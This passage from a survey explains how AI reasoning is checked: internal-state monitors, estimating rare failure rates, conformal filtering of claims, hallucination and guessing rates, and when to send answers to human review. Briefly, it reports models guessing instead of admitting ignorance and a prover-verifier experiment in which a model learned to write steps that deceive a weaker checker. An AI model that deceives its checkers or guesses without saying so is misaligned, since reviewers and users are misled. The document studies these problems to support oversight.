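The description is still written by a language model whose training does not directly reward truth, so a false statement could survive if it helped the second model reconstruct the numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used independent methods to confirm the tool's findings in their case studies. Anyone who relies on a single description without such confirmation is checking the model's written reasoning against another unverified explanation.

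Anthropic now checks models in use with monitors based on tools of this kind. Lindsey writes that the tools are useful but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The tools also need access to the numbers inside a model, which companies don't give to customers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions for several popular open models, so outsiders can examine those models. With a commercial model, outsiders can still add hints and reverse questions, but they have to judge the results from the model's answer or a summary of its reasoning.

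## How can the inputs on which a model fails be found?

The checks described so far mostly test one answer at a time. Someone who plans to ask a model thousands of similar questions also needs to know how often it will be wrong, and on which questions. If the model is nearly always right, finding this out by trial and error takes a very large number of questions.

A model's failure probability is the chance that it fails on an input drawn at random from a stated distribution, so it depends on the distribution as well as the model. A program that is wrong only when it divides by seven will often fail for someone who converts weekly totals into daily averages, but never for someone who only adds. Divisions by seven are this program's failure region, a set of inputs on which it fails much more often than it does overall.

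### Why plain sampling is expensive

The obvious method is to draw n inputs at random, check the answers and report the share that are wrong. If the true rate is p, the typical error of this estimate (its standard error) is √(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose a model is right 99.999% of the time, which engineers call "five nines", so p is 1 in 100,000. To measure p to within a tenth of its value, the standard error has to be 1 in a million:

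n ≈ p / (standard error)² = 10⁻⁵ / (10⁻⁶)² = 10⁷.

If a model fails on one question in 100,000, ten million trials produce only about 100 failures, and the precision of the estimated failure rate depends on that number. A test of 1,000 questions would contain no failures 99% of the time. A perfect score on it would prove little, because a model that failed on 0.3% of questions would still get one 5% of the time.

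Importance sampling needs fewer trials. The tester draws suspect inputs more often than they normally occur, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. Suppose 1% of all questions come from one part of the input space, where a model fails 10% of the time, and the model never fails elsewhere. The true failure rate is 0.1%. A tester who knows where this part is can draw half of the sample from it. Each failure there gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, which is the part's share of real questions divided by its share of the sample.

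| With 1,000 samples | Plain sampling | Half from the failing part |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the failing part | 10 | 500 |
| Expected failures | 1 | 50 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 0.02 |
| Expected estimate | 1/1,000 = 0.1% | 50 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.1% |
| Standard error (percentage points) | 0.1 | 0.014 |

Plain sampling would need about 53,000 samples to match the precision in the last column. To reach that precision with fewer samples, the tester first has to find the failing part.

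### Learning where a model fails

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, use a model's own mistakes to find the inputs on which it fails. They turned nine grade-school word problems into templates, each with roughly 100,000 versions. In one, the model has to work out how many blue golf balls a juggler has from the total number of balls, the fraction that are golf balls, and the fraction of those that are blue. The names, numbers and fractions vary, and a formula gives the right answer to every version.

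The model answers each version several times, and its most common answer counts as its final one. This majority vote removes occasional mistakes but leaves those the model repeats. For the small model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, raising the number of votes from 4 to 16 cut the failure rate on one template from 0.295% to 0.020%, but the rate on another fell only from 12.5% to 7.2%.

The remaining failures were heavily concentrated. On the juggling problem, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when the second fraction was 2/7. With 168 balls, half of them golf balls, it correctly found 84 golf balls but then wrote 84 × 2/7 = 12 instead of 24. The template has 31 possible fractions, so failures were about 25 times as common with 2/7 as overall. Even so, the published rates imply that the model was right about 99% of the time with 2/7, so the fraction alone does not make it fail.

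To find such values automatically, Kim and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, a technique from the 1990s for studying rare events:

1. Draw questions with every value of every parameter equally likely.
2. Collect the questions that the model gets wrong, and calculate how often each value appears among them, with weights that correct for any bias in the draw.
3. Move the probability of drawing each value a tenth of the way towards that frequency.
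4. Draw new questions with these probabilities, and repeat for ten rounds.
5. Mix in some evenly drawn questions, so that no part of the template goes untested, and estimate the failure rate by importance sampling.

If the 82% figure were known exactly from the start, the share of questions with 2/7 would rise from 3% to 11% after one round and to about 55% after ten.

This method needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than plain sampling for the same precision. The largest reduction was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a problem about harvesting fruit. The published statistics imply that nearly all of the model's failures involved the same two numbers, apparently 35 and 43, which it repeatedly multiplied incorrectly. One in 540 versions of the problem contains that pair, and the majority answer was wrong in about half of the versions that do.

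Most failures are less concentrated. Across the 17 combinations of model and template with the most votes, the median saving was about 4.6 times, and no other combination exceeded about 17 times. There was almost no saving on templates where the model failed often and for varied reasons. These figures also use the best settings for each case, which a new user would not know in advance.

Despite the paper's title, the lowest failure rate it measures is 0.017%, which is 17 times the five-nines level of 0.001%. The method can't start until it has seen a failure. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, there is a 37% chance that ten rounds of 10,000 questions would contain no failures. The method also adjusts each parameter separately, so if a model failed only on 35 × 43 and 45 × 17, it would waste about half its effort on 35 × 17 and 45 × 43.

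The measured failure rates show differences between models that an ordinary test would miss, but which model does better depends on the problem. With 16 votes, gpt-oss-20b failed less often than Gemini on versions of a problem about popcorn (0.37% against 2.6%) but more often on versions of a problem about dice (2.6% against 0.34%).

### Methods from reliability engineering

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. Civil aviation usually aims for no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or 114,000 years of flight. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical test could establish such reliability in practice. Simulation can help when the target is less extreme. In *Adaptive importance sampling for probabilistic validation of advanced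 driver assistance systems*, Gietelink, De Schutter and Verhaegen (2006) ran simulations in rounds and used each round's results to choose where to sample next, much as Kim and colleagues do.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the failure probability. A search for any failure often converges on one failure and leaves the others unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

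Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Their program simulates an encounter many times and learns which pilot manoeuvres lead to a near collision. It gets a reward if the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and a penalty that grows with the distance between them if they don't. Improbable manoeuvres also reduce the reward, since almost any system fails if a pilot suddenly swerves into another aircraft.

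The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. In a comparison with equal computing time, plain sampling found none. With three aircraft, some failures occurred because all three pilots received the same instruction, a rare problem that the developers knew about and were working on. The search looks for bad luck, and the aircraft start in positions likely to bring them close together, so the 18% is not a failure probability.

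Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters that ACAS X handled badly and its predecessor, TCAS, handled well. They found such encounters from 10 of 2,700 starting positions, and found ones that TCAS handled badly and ACAS X handled well from 22. A company replacing one language model with another could run the same kind of search, because a new model with a better average score may still fail on questions that the old one answered correctly.

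The aircraft search has two advantages over a search for wrong answers. Radar records show how likely each manoeuvre is, and the distance between the aircraft shows whether the search is getting closer to a failure. When an answer is simply right or wrong, the search has no similar measure of progress.

Some newer methods try to estimate how often language models produce rare outputs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses signals from inside the model to identify unfinished responses that seem likely to become harmful, and spends more of its samples on continuing those. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into stages. If six successive stages each have a probability of one in ten, the whole event has a probability of one in a million. The paper also reports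 that an earlier method, which searches for inputs that trigger a given output, often finds none for the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as zero.

### Searching open-ended questions

Because most questions don't come from a template, *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has another language model write new questions. That model starts from existing benchmark questions and uses web search and code to establish the right answers. At each turn, the program requests either a question on a topic it has not covered or a variation on an earlier question.

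The program builds on the earlier question with the highest score. The score is the share of follow-up questions that the model got wrong, plus a bonus that is larger the fewer follow-ups the program has tried. Suppose the model failed on 6 of 10 follow-ups to question A and 1 of 2 follow-ups to question B. With a standard form of the bonus, A scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 and B scores 0.5 + 1.1 = 1.6, so the program builds on B next. The bonus keeps the program from exploring only the first weakness it finds.

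A language model then describes each error, and the program groups failures by the question and this description. To find what a group has in common, a language model compares typical failures with borderline ones and with similar questions that the model answered correctly. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this produced 11 groups, while failures on the existing benchmarks formed only 2. But about half of that model's failures fit into no group.

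When ProbeLLM started its search from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B got 86% of the resulting questions wrong, compared with 67% for an earlier method, AutoDetect. ProbeLLM seeks out hard questions and applies no weights to correct for this, so these figures don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and judged the answers, so some apparent failures may be its own mistakes. Huang and colleagues report that human reviewers confirmed the quality of the questions and verdicts.

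### Prompts that fail only sometimes

If a prompt produces a bad response 1% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one bad response is 5% in five attempts and 78% in 150. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, compares repeated attempts to the accelerated tests that engineers use to make a component fail sooner. In a first experiment, the failure rate rose from 5.5% to 7.6% as the setting that controls randomness went from 0, its lowest value, to 1.

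Running every prompt 150 times takes a lot of computation, so Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested whether a program could predict which prompts were worth running that many times. They used 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark, where a failure is an unsafe response rather than a wrong answer. They ran each prompt five times and trained the program to predict failures from the prompt's wording and meaning. They then checked the predictions against a separate run of 150 responses per prompt.

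| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 responses | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts with a failure in 150 responses | 790 | 214 |
| Share of these hidden failures in the top-ranked 10% | 25.4% | 18.7% |

Five responses per prompt were enough to measure the overall failure rate, but they missed about half of the prompts on which Qwen could fail. Testing the tenth of the remaining prompts that a trained program ranked most likely to fail would find 201 of the 790 missed prompts, compared with about 79 for a random tenth. Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed, which requires no trained program, worked almost as well for Qwen.

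Some of the hidden failures may be errors by the AI judge. With 150 responses per prompt, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 860 would produce about 790 "hidden failures" from its errors alone. One of the researchers checked 200 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 80%, but a sample that small can't rule out a false-alarm rate that low.

### What a search can miss

All of these methods need a way to tell whether the model has failed. A formula does this for the word problems. Elsewhere a verifier has to decide, and any right answers it rejects are counted as failures. If a model fails on 0.1% of questions and the verifier wrongly rejects 1% of right answers, the measured failure rate will be about 1.1%. The strongest AI verifiers of advanced proofs reject about a fifth of valid proofs, so they can't measure failure rates anywhere near as low as 0.1%.

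The cross-entropy method also needs inputs that a few parameters can describe. The question about Charlie's benefits would make a good template, because a tester could vary his birth year, the year of the claim and the age limit. But no choice of those values produces a child who spends nine months of the year at university, and the model may fail in that case.

A failure rate measured on one set of inputs may not apply to another. In the studies that Lee and colleagues cite, ACAS X had near-collisions in 0.017% of one set of simulated encounters and 1.9% of another. The word-problem rates assume that every value is equally common, but a teacher would use 1/2 far more often than 2/7.

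A tester can correct for some changes without running the model again. If the failing part in the earlier example grew from 1% to 5% of all questions, the overall failure rate would rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, and the tester could calculate this from the 10% rate within that part. This doesn't work if people start asking kinds of questions that nobody tested, or if the company updates the model.

The most serious risk is a failure region that the tester never suspected. Suppose the model in the earlier example also failed on 10% of the questions in a second part that also makes up 1% of the total. The true failure rate would be 0.2%. About five of the tester's 1,000 samples would fall in the second part, and 60% of the time the model would answer all of them correctly. The tester would then report a failure rate of about 0.1% with a narrow margin of error and miss half of the failures.

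More sampling reduces the risk of missing a failure but can't eliminate it. Corso and colleagues point out that proving the absence of failures by sampling could take an infinite number of samples. Formal verification can cover every input, but large neural networks are generally too big for it.

### Regions of faulty steps

All of these searches check the final answer or response, so they count a right answer with a wrong step as a success. If a model regularly made the "at most 15" mistake from Charlie's case, its measured failure rate would be zero until the age limit fell far enough for the mistake to change the answer. A search for regions of inputs where the model's steps are faulty could reveal the weakness before then.

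*Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Parupudi, 2025) seems to be the closest attempt. Parupudi had GPT-3.5 Turbo solve 1,000 grade-school word problems and grouped every sentence of its reasoning by meaning. Sentences about calculating the total cost of items appeared only in solutions with right answers, while sentences about counting combinations with restrictions appeared only in solutions with wrong answers.

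But this method grades each sentence by whether the solution's final answer is right, so it counts correct sentences as failures when the answer is wrong and wrong sentences as successes when the answer is right. The group about combinations also has only 11 sentences, which could come from just one or two problems.

Other researchers study reasoning steps without mapping them across inputs. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) locates failures within long traces by tracking how each step changes the state of a solution. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that errors in a small model's traces often begin early and spread through later steps that look reasonable. *TRUE* (2026) comes closer to a map because it collects recurring faults from the reasoning on a group of similar problems, but it measures the faults' effect by whether the final predictions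 are correct.

Nobody appears to have estimated how often a model's steps are wrong across a stated distribution of inputs, judging each step on its own merits. Templates would make this possible for simple problems. In the juggling problem, a program could check the intermediate result of 84 golf balls as well as the final answer of 24 blue ones. It would also have to accept other valid routes, such as taking 2/7 of all 168 balls to get 48 and halving it. In law or open-ended science, a verifier would have to judge the steps, and rare faults in the model's reasoning would be hard to distinguish from the verifier's own mistakes.

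## When should a system withhold an answer or send it to a person?

A failure rate describes a large set of questions, so a system deciding what to do with one answer needs an estimate of how likely that answer is to be wrong. It can get this estimate by having a verifier score each step of the reasoning and then combining the scores.

### Combining step scores

Ought's *Checking reasoning steps*, a programming tutorial, uses a word problem in which Beth bakes eight dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally. The solution works out that 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, that 12 × 8 = 96 cookies, and that 96/16 = 6 each, and then states the answer as 6. A language model judged these four steps 76%, 57%, 51% and 83% likely to be right. Multiplying the scores gives

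0.76 × 0.57 × 0.51 × 0.83 = 0.18,

although all four steps are right.

Multiplying the scores is correct here because the model scored each step on the assumption that the earlier ones were right, and the product of those chances is the chance that the whole chain is right. The result is too low because the scores are too low, starting with 57% for 12 × 8 = 96. The last step only restates the one before it, so it should have scored close to 100%, but it scored 83%, which lowers the product from 22% to 18%.

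Some verifiers score each step without assuming that the earlier ones are right. Multiplying these scores gives the chance that the whole argument is right only if the steps fail independently, and they rarely do. If we knew only these four separate scores, that chance could be anything from 0 to 51%. It would be 51% if the other steps failed only when the third did. It could be zero because the four chances of error add up to 133%, which is enough for every case to contain an error.

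Multiplying the steps' probabilities can also understate the chance that an answer is right, because the answer can be right even when a step is wrong, as in Charlie's case. Redundant support can lead to the opposite mistake of overstating that chance. Suppose two calculations of a bridge's load limit agree, and each is 80% likely to be right. If they fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is only 4%. But if the only doubt is about a survey that both rely on, the second calculation adds nothing and the chance of error is still 20%.

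Multiplying step scores penalises long arguments, since 20 steps at 98% each give 67%. To avoid this, *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) uses a weighted geometric mean during training. An unweighted geometric mean gives the cookie solution 65%. This is a typical score per step, which is useful for ranking arguments but isn't the chance that the whole argument is right.

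### Calibration and answering less often

A scorer is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it rates 80% likely to be right are right, and likewise for every other rating. The cookie example can't show that Ought's scorer is miscalibrated, because even with a calibrated scorer, four steps with such ratings would all be right 18% of the time. Testing calibration requires many scored answers that are known to be right or wrong.

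A system with calibrated scores can lower its error rate by abstaining, which means withholding the answers it is least sure of. Suppose it receives 1,000 questions and rates 600 of its answers 98% likely to be right, 300 of them 80% and 100 of them 50%.

| Lowest rating it will answer at | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Error rate (%) | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 122 | 12.2 | 0 |
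| 80% | 900 | 72 | 8.0 | 50 |
| 98% | 600 | 12 | 2.0 | 290 |

Calibration alone does not let a system choose which answers to withhold. A scorer that rated every answer 87.8% would be perfectly calibrated on these questions, but every answer would have the same score.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee even if the scores are badly calibrated, because it uses them only for ranking and sets the threshold from past cases. In 2024 Mohri and Hashimoto used it to remove doubtful claims from a language model's answer.

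Their method starts with a calibration set of n answers in which people have marked every claim true or false. Each claim also has a confidence score. For each answer, the program finds the lowest cutoff that removes all the false claims. If an answer has true claims at 0.95 and 0.7 and a false one at 0.8, its cutoff is 0.8, and the true claim at 0.7 goes too. The program then sorts the n cutoffs from smallest to largest and uses the one in position

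k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the error rate the user will tolerate and the brackets mean rounding up.

With 99 answers and a 10% error target, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest cutoff. If it is 0.85, the system deletes every claim in a new answer that scores 0.85 or less. The new answer's own cutoff is unknown, but if the answer resembles the old ones, its cutoff is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among theirs. The threshold is high enough in 90 of those positions, so the chance that no false claim remains is 90%. In general, this chance lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), provided no two cutoffs are equal.

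A 1% target would use the 99th cutoff, which is the largest. For any stricter target, 99 examples are too few and the system has to withhold everything. The guarantee still holds with a poor scorer, but the system has to delete more true claims.

In a multiple-choice test, the output is a set of options instead of a set of claims. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this set contains the right option with probability at least 1 − α. A system could send a question to a person whenever the set has more than one option.

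### Deleting steps without breaking the argument

Mohri and Hashimoto's method suits a biography, where each claim is true or false by itself. In an argument, deleting one step can leave a later step without support. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, show this with a problem about a straight line through (2, −5), (p, −14), (p + 2, −17) and (13, q). The task is to find p + q. The model's solution begins:

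1. The slope is −3/2.
2. The slope is also −9/(p − 2).
3. Setting these equal gives −3/2 = −9/(p − 2).

It correctly finds p = 8 and −3/2 = (q + 5)/11, but then doesn't subtract the 5 and gets q = −16.5 instead of −21.5. The older method removed this error and the wrong total that followed from it. It also removed step 2, which is true, so "setting these equal" in step 3 no longer referred to anything.

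Rubin-Toles and colleagues require coherent factuality, meaning that each claim kept in the answer follows from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. Their method uses GPT-4o to draw a graph of which claims support which. To score a claim, it has GPT-4 answer the question five more times and counts how often the claim reappears. For each possible threshold, it removes the claims that score below the threshold, then every claim that has lost any of its support. It then uses conformal prediction to choose among the arguments that are left.

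On competition mathematics, this gave 90% factuality while keeping about 80% of the claims, or 85% factuality while keeping nearly 90% of them. But at the 90% factuality setting, 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer, so fewer than 60% of all outputs were both error-free and complete enough to answer the question. The others may still be useful as a starting point. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave the filtered arguments back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps, its error rate was about 11%, compared with 28% when it answered from scratch and 17% when it worked from arguments filtered by the older method.

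*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the method assumes the true dependencies between claims are known, which may not be the case in practice. The objection is only partly fair, because if people judge the filtered arguments directly during calibration, a bad graph can't lower factuality below the target, though the system may delete more than necessary. The graph's accuracy matters more if annotators save time by judging claims one at a time and trusting the graph for the rest. GPT-4o also struggled to draw graphs for long solutions.

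### Keeping more of the argument

Stricter targets remove far more of an answer. Hittesdorf and colleagues tested the method on 202 mathematics problems. GPT-5-mini's solutions averaged 7.3 claims, and at a 97% target the method kept 0.73 claims per problem, about a tenth. They then replaced the count of reappearing claims with a learned score that also reflects a claim's place in the graph and whether it agrees with its supporting claims. This raised the number kept to 1.76, about a quarter of the solution.

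About 81% of the solutions had no errors, so a system that deleted nothing would already be 81% factual. To reach 90%, it has to remove the errors from about half of the flawed solutions, and to reach 97%, from about five in six. It can't identify which solutions are flawed, so it has to cut the sound ones as well.

Scoring claims by how often they reappear especially penalizes unusual methods. One solution had 12 claims, all correct, but relied on Vieta's formulas, which the model rarely used when it solved the problem again. At a 94% target, filtering with the older score removed all 12 claims, while filtering with the learned score kept nine.

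Both methods wait for a complete solution. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks the score as each step is added and stops at a calibrated threshold. The paper compares a learned rule for combining step risks with three simple ones. The table gives the share of steps each rule kept at a 90% target. All four rules met the target to within a percentage point.

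| Rule for combining step risks | Competition mathematics (%) | Grade-school word problems (%) | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.8 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| Average | 22.8 | 17.3 | 16.3 |
| Largest single risk | 35.7 | 25.1 | 18.4 |
| Learned | 34.8 | 26.9 | 25.3 |

Adding up risks has the same fault as multiplying probabilities, because the total grows with every step and the system stops almost at once. Wang and colleagues report that their learned rule always kept the most steps of any valid rule, but on competition mathematics, using the largest single risk worked just as well. The learned rule was much better only on general knowledge.

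They also measured how filtering affects a model that then uses the result. Pruning a finished solution turned 39% to 77% of right answers into wrong ones, depending on the model and the problems. Stopping early turned 3% to 45% of right answers into wrong ones. These figures are rough because some come from only 50 questions and the reference answers came from a model rethinking the problem. Still, they suggest that a filter can satisfy its guarantee and make the final answer worse.

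### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies only to the average error rate across all questions. Suppose a system answers 900 ordinary questions with an error rate of 4% and 100 difficult ones with an error rate of 64%. It makes 36 + 64 = 100 errors in 1,000 answers and so meets its 10% target, although most of its answers to difficult questions are wrong. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that an exact guarantee for each question is impossible without strong assumptions. A user can calibrate separately for groups known in advance, such as tax cases and benefits cases, but this doesn't protect against high error rates in groups that nobody has identified, and each group needs enough labelled examples of its own.

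The average also covers all the calibration sets the user might have collected. With any one set of 99 answers, the true success rate will typically be within about three percentage points of 90%.

The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the old ones, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. It means that nobody could tell from the data which cases came first. If the company updates its model, or customers start asking about a new law, the guarantee no longer holds for the old threshold. "Factual" also means whatever the people who labelled the calibration set accepted. If they overlooked a type of error, the system will let it through at an unknown rate.

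### How often models guess

A model can also abstain on its own by replying that it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions on subjects such as law, health and engineering. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct (wrong answers, partial answers and refusals). This is roughly how often a model guesses when it doesn't know.

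In November the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The lowest rate on the firm's current list is 4%, shared by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Carbon also had the highest overall score on the test in late October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), but Claude Fable 5.2 has since overtaken it.

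Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a guessing rate of 51%, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate later rose to 59%, but this may be because the firm removed the easiest questions from the test in October.

A model with a high rate can still get most of its answers right. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, the most of any model, and had a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable was wrong on about 12% of the questions and declined or partly answered the other 9%. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 57% of the questions it didn't get right, but only 13% of the answers it gave were wrong. A model that answered 60% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 4% of the rest would be wrong less than 3% of the time when it answered, but it would leave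 far more questions unanswered.

Artificial Analysis (2025) attributes guessing to tests that give credit for right answers and no penalty for wrong ones, since a model scores best on them by always guessing. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, guessing raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer loses nine times as many, the model must be more than 90% sure. These rates come from questions of fact, though, so they don't show how often a model will guess at a step in a proof or a design calculation.

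### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Sending a doubtful answer to a person helps only if that person finds the mistake. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers planted gaps, contradictions and fabrications in AI explanations of moral judgements about images, and varied how confident the explanations sounded. People often trusted a flawed explanation if they agreed with its conclusion, and a confident tone made them less likely to notice errors. Moral judgements may be especially hard to check, whereas an engineer can recalculate a load. The same paper cites evidence that a person's attitude to AI predicts error detection better than demographics do, and that enthusiasts rely on AI too much.

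Experts also miss errors even when they are looking for them. In the disputed olympiad proofs that Huang and colleagues re-examined, human graders had often overlooked a critical error, so nobody should treat an expert's approval as final.

Showing a reviewer the model's steps can help or mislead. In OpenAI's prover-verifier experiments, this depended on whether the model had learned to write the steps for a weaker checker or to deceive one. Raw reasoning traces are hard for people to interpret. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) asked people which step in a trace had influenced a later one, and compared their answers with what happened when the steps were altered. They were right about 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A reviewer can still check whether a step is true, but shouldn't expect to see which earlier step caused an error.

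Filtering might make a reviewer's work easier. Rubin-Toles and colleagues found that AI graders made fewer mistakes on coherently filtered arguments than on the older method's output, but left tests with people to future work.

Careful review is slow. Annotators for the Hard2Verify benchmark spent, on average, at least two and a half hours per solution, or 16 minutes per step. They were producing labels for a benchmark, so an ordinary reviewer would probably work faster and miss more.

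### A rule for sending answers to review

Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, L the loss if someone acts on a wrong answer, d the share of wrong answers that a reviewer catches, and c the cost of a review. A review prevents an expected loss of p × d × L, so it is worth paying for when

p × d × L > c, or p > c/(d × L).

Suppose a wrong answer costs $20,000, a reviewer catches 60% of errors, and a review takes two and a half hours at $120 an hour, or $300. Review is worthwhile if the chance of error is above 300/(0.6 × 20,000) = 2.5%. If the reviewer trusts the answers too much and catches only 30% of errors, the threshold doubles to 5%. Answers with a 2.5% to 5% chance of error are no safer than before, but this reviewer would now catch too few of their errors to justify the fee.

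The third option is to withhold the answer and have a person do the work from scratch. Suppose this costs $1,500 and produces no errors, and that a reviewer who finds an error can fix it at no extra cost. The expected costs are then:

| Chance that the answer is wrong | Release it | Review it | Withhold it | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200 | $380 | $1,500 | release |
| 5% | $1,000 | $700 | $1,500 | review |
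| 20% | $4,000 | $1,900 | $1,500 | withhold |

Review costs the $300 fee plus the expected cost of errors that the reviewer misses. At a 20% chance of error, the missed errors add 0.2 × 0.4 × $20,000 = $1,600. Withholding is the cheapest option when the chance of error is above 15%.

False alarms raise the threshold for review slightly. If the reviewer also rejects 10% of right answers, and each false alarm costs $500 in unnecessary work, the threshold rises from 2.5% to 2.9%.

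This calculation is still needed when a system has a conformal guarantee. With a 10% target, an answer of average difficulty may have a 10% chance of containing a false claim, four times the level at which review is worthwhile in this example. The rule also depends on a realistic p. If someone used the cookie solution's product as its chance of being right, p would be 82%, and the system would withhold a correct answer.

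The detection rate is the easiest of these numbers to guess wrongly, but an organisation can measure it by planting errors in answers it sends to reviewers. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of people reviewing AI-written plans, is a good model. It avoided obvious mistakes and used ones that could come from misreading the task, overgeneralising or leaving the reasoning incomplete. If reviewers caught 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. The threshold for review would then be between 2.1% and 3.3%, which is precise enough for most decisions if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.
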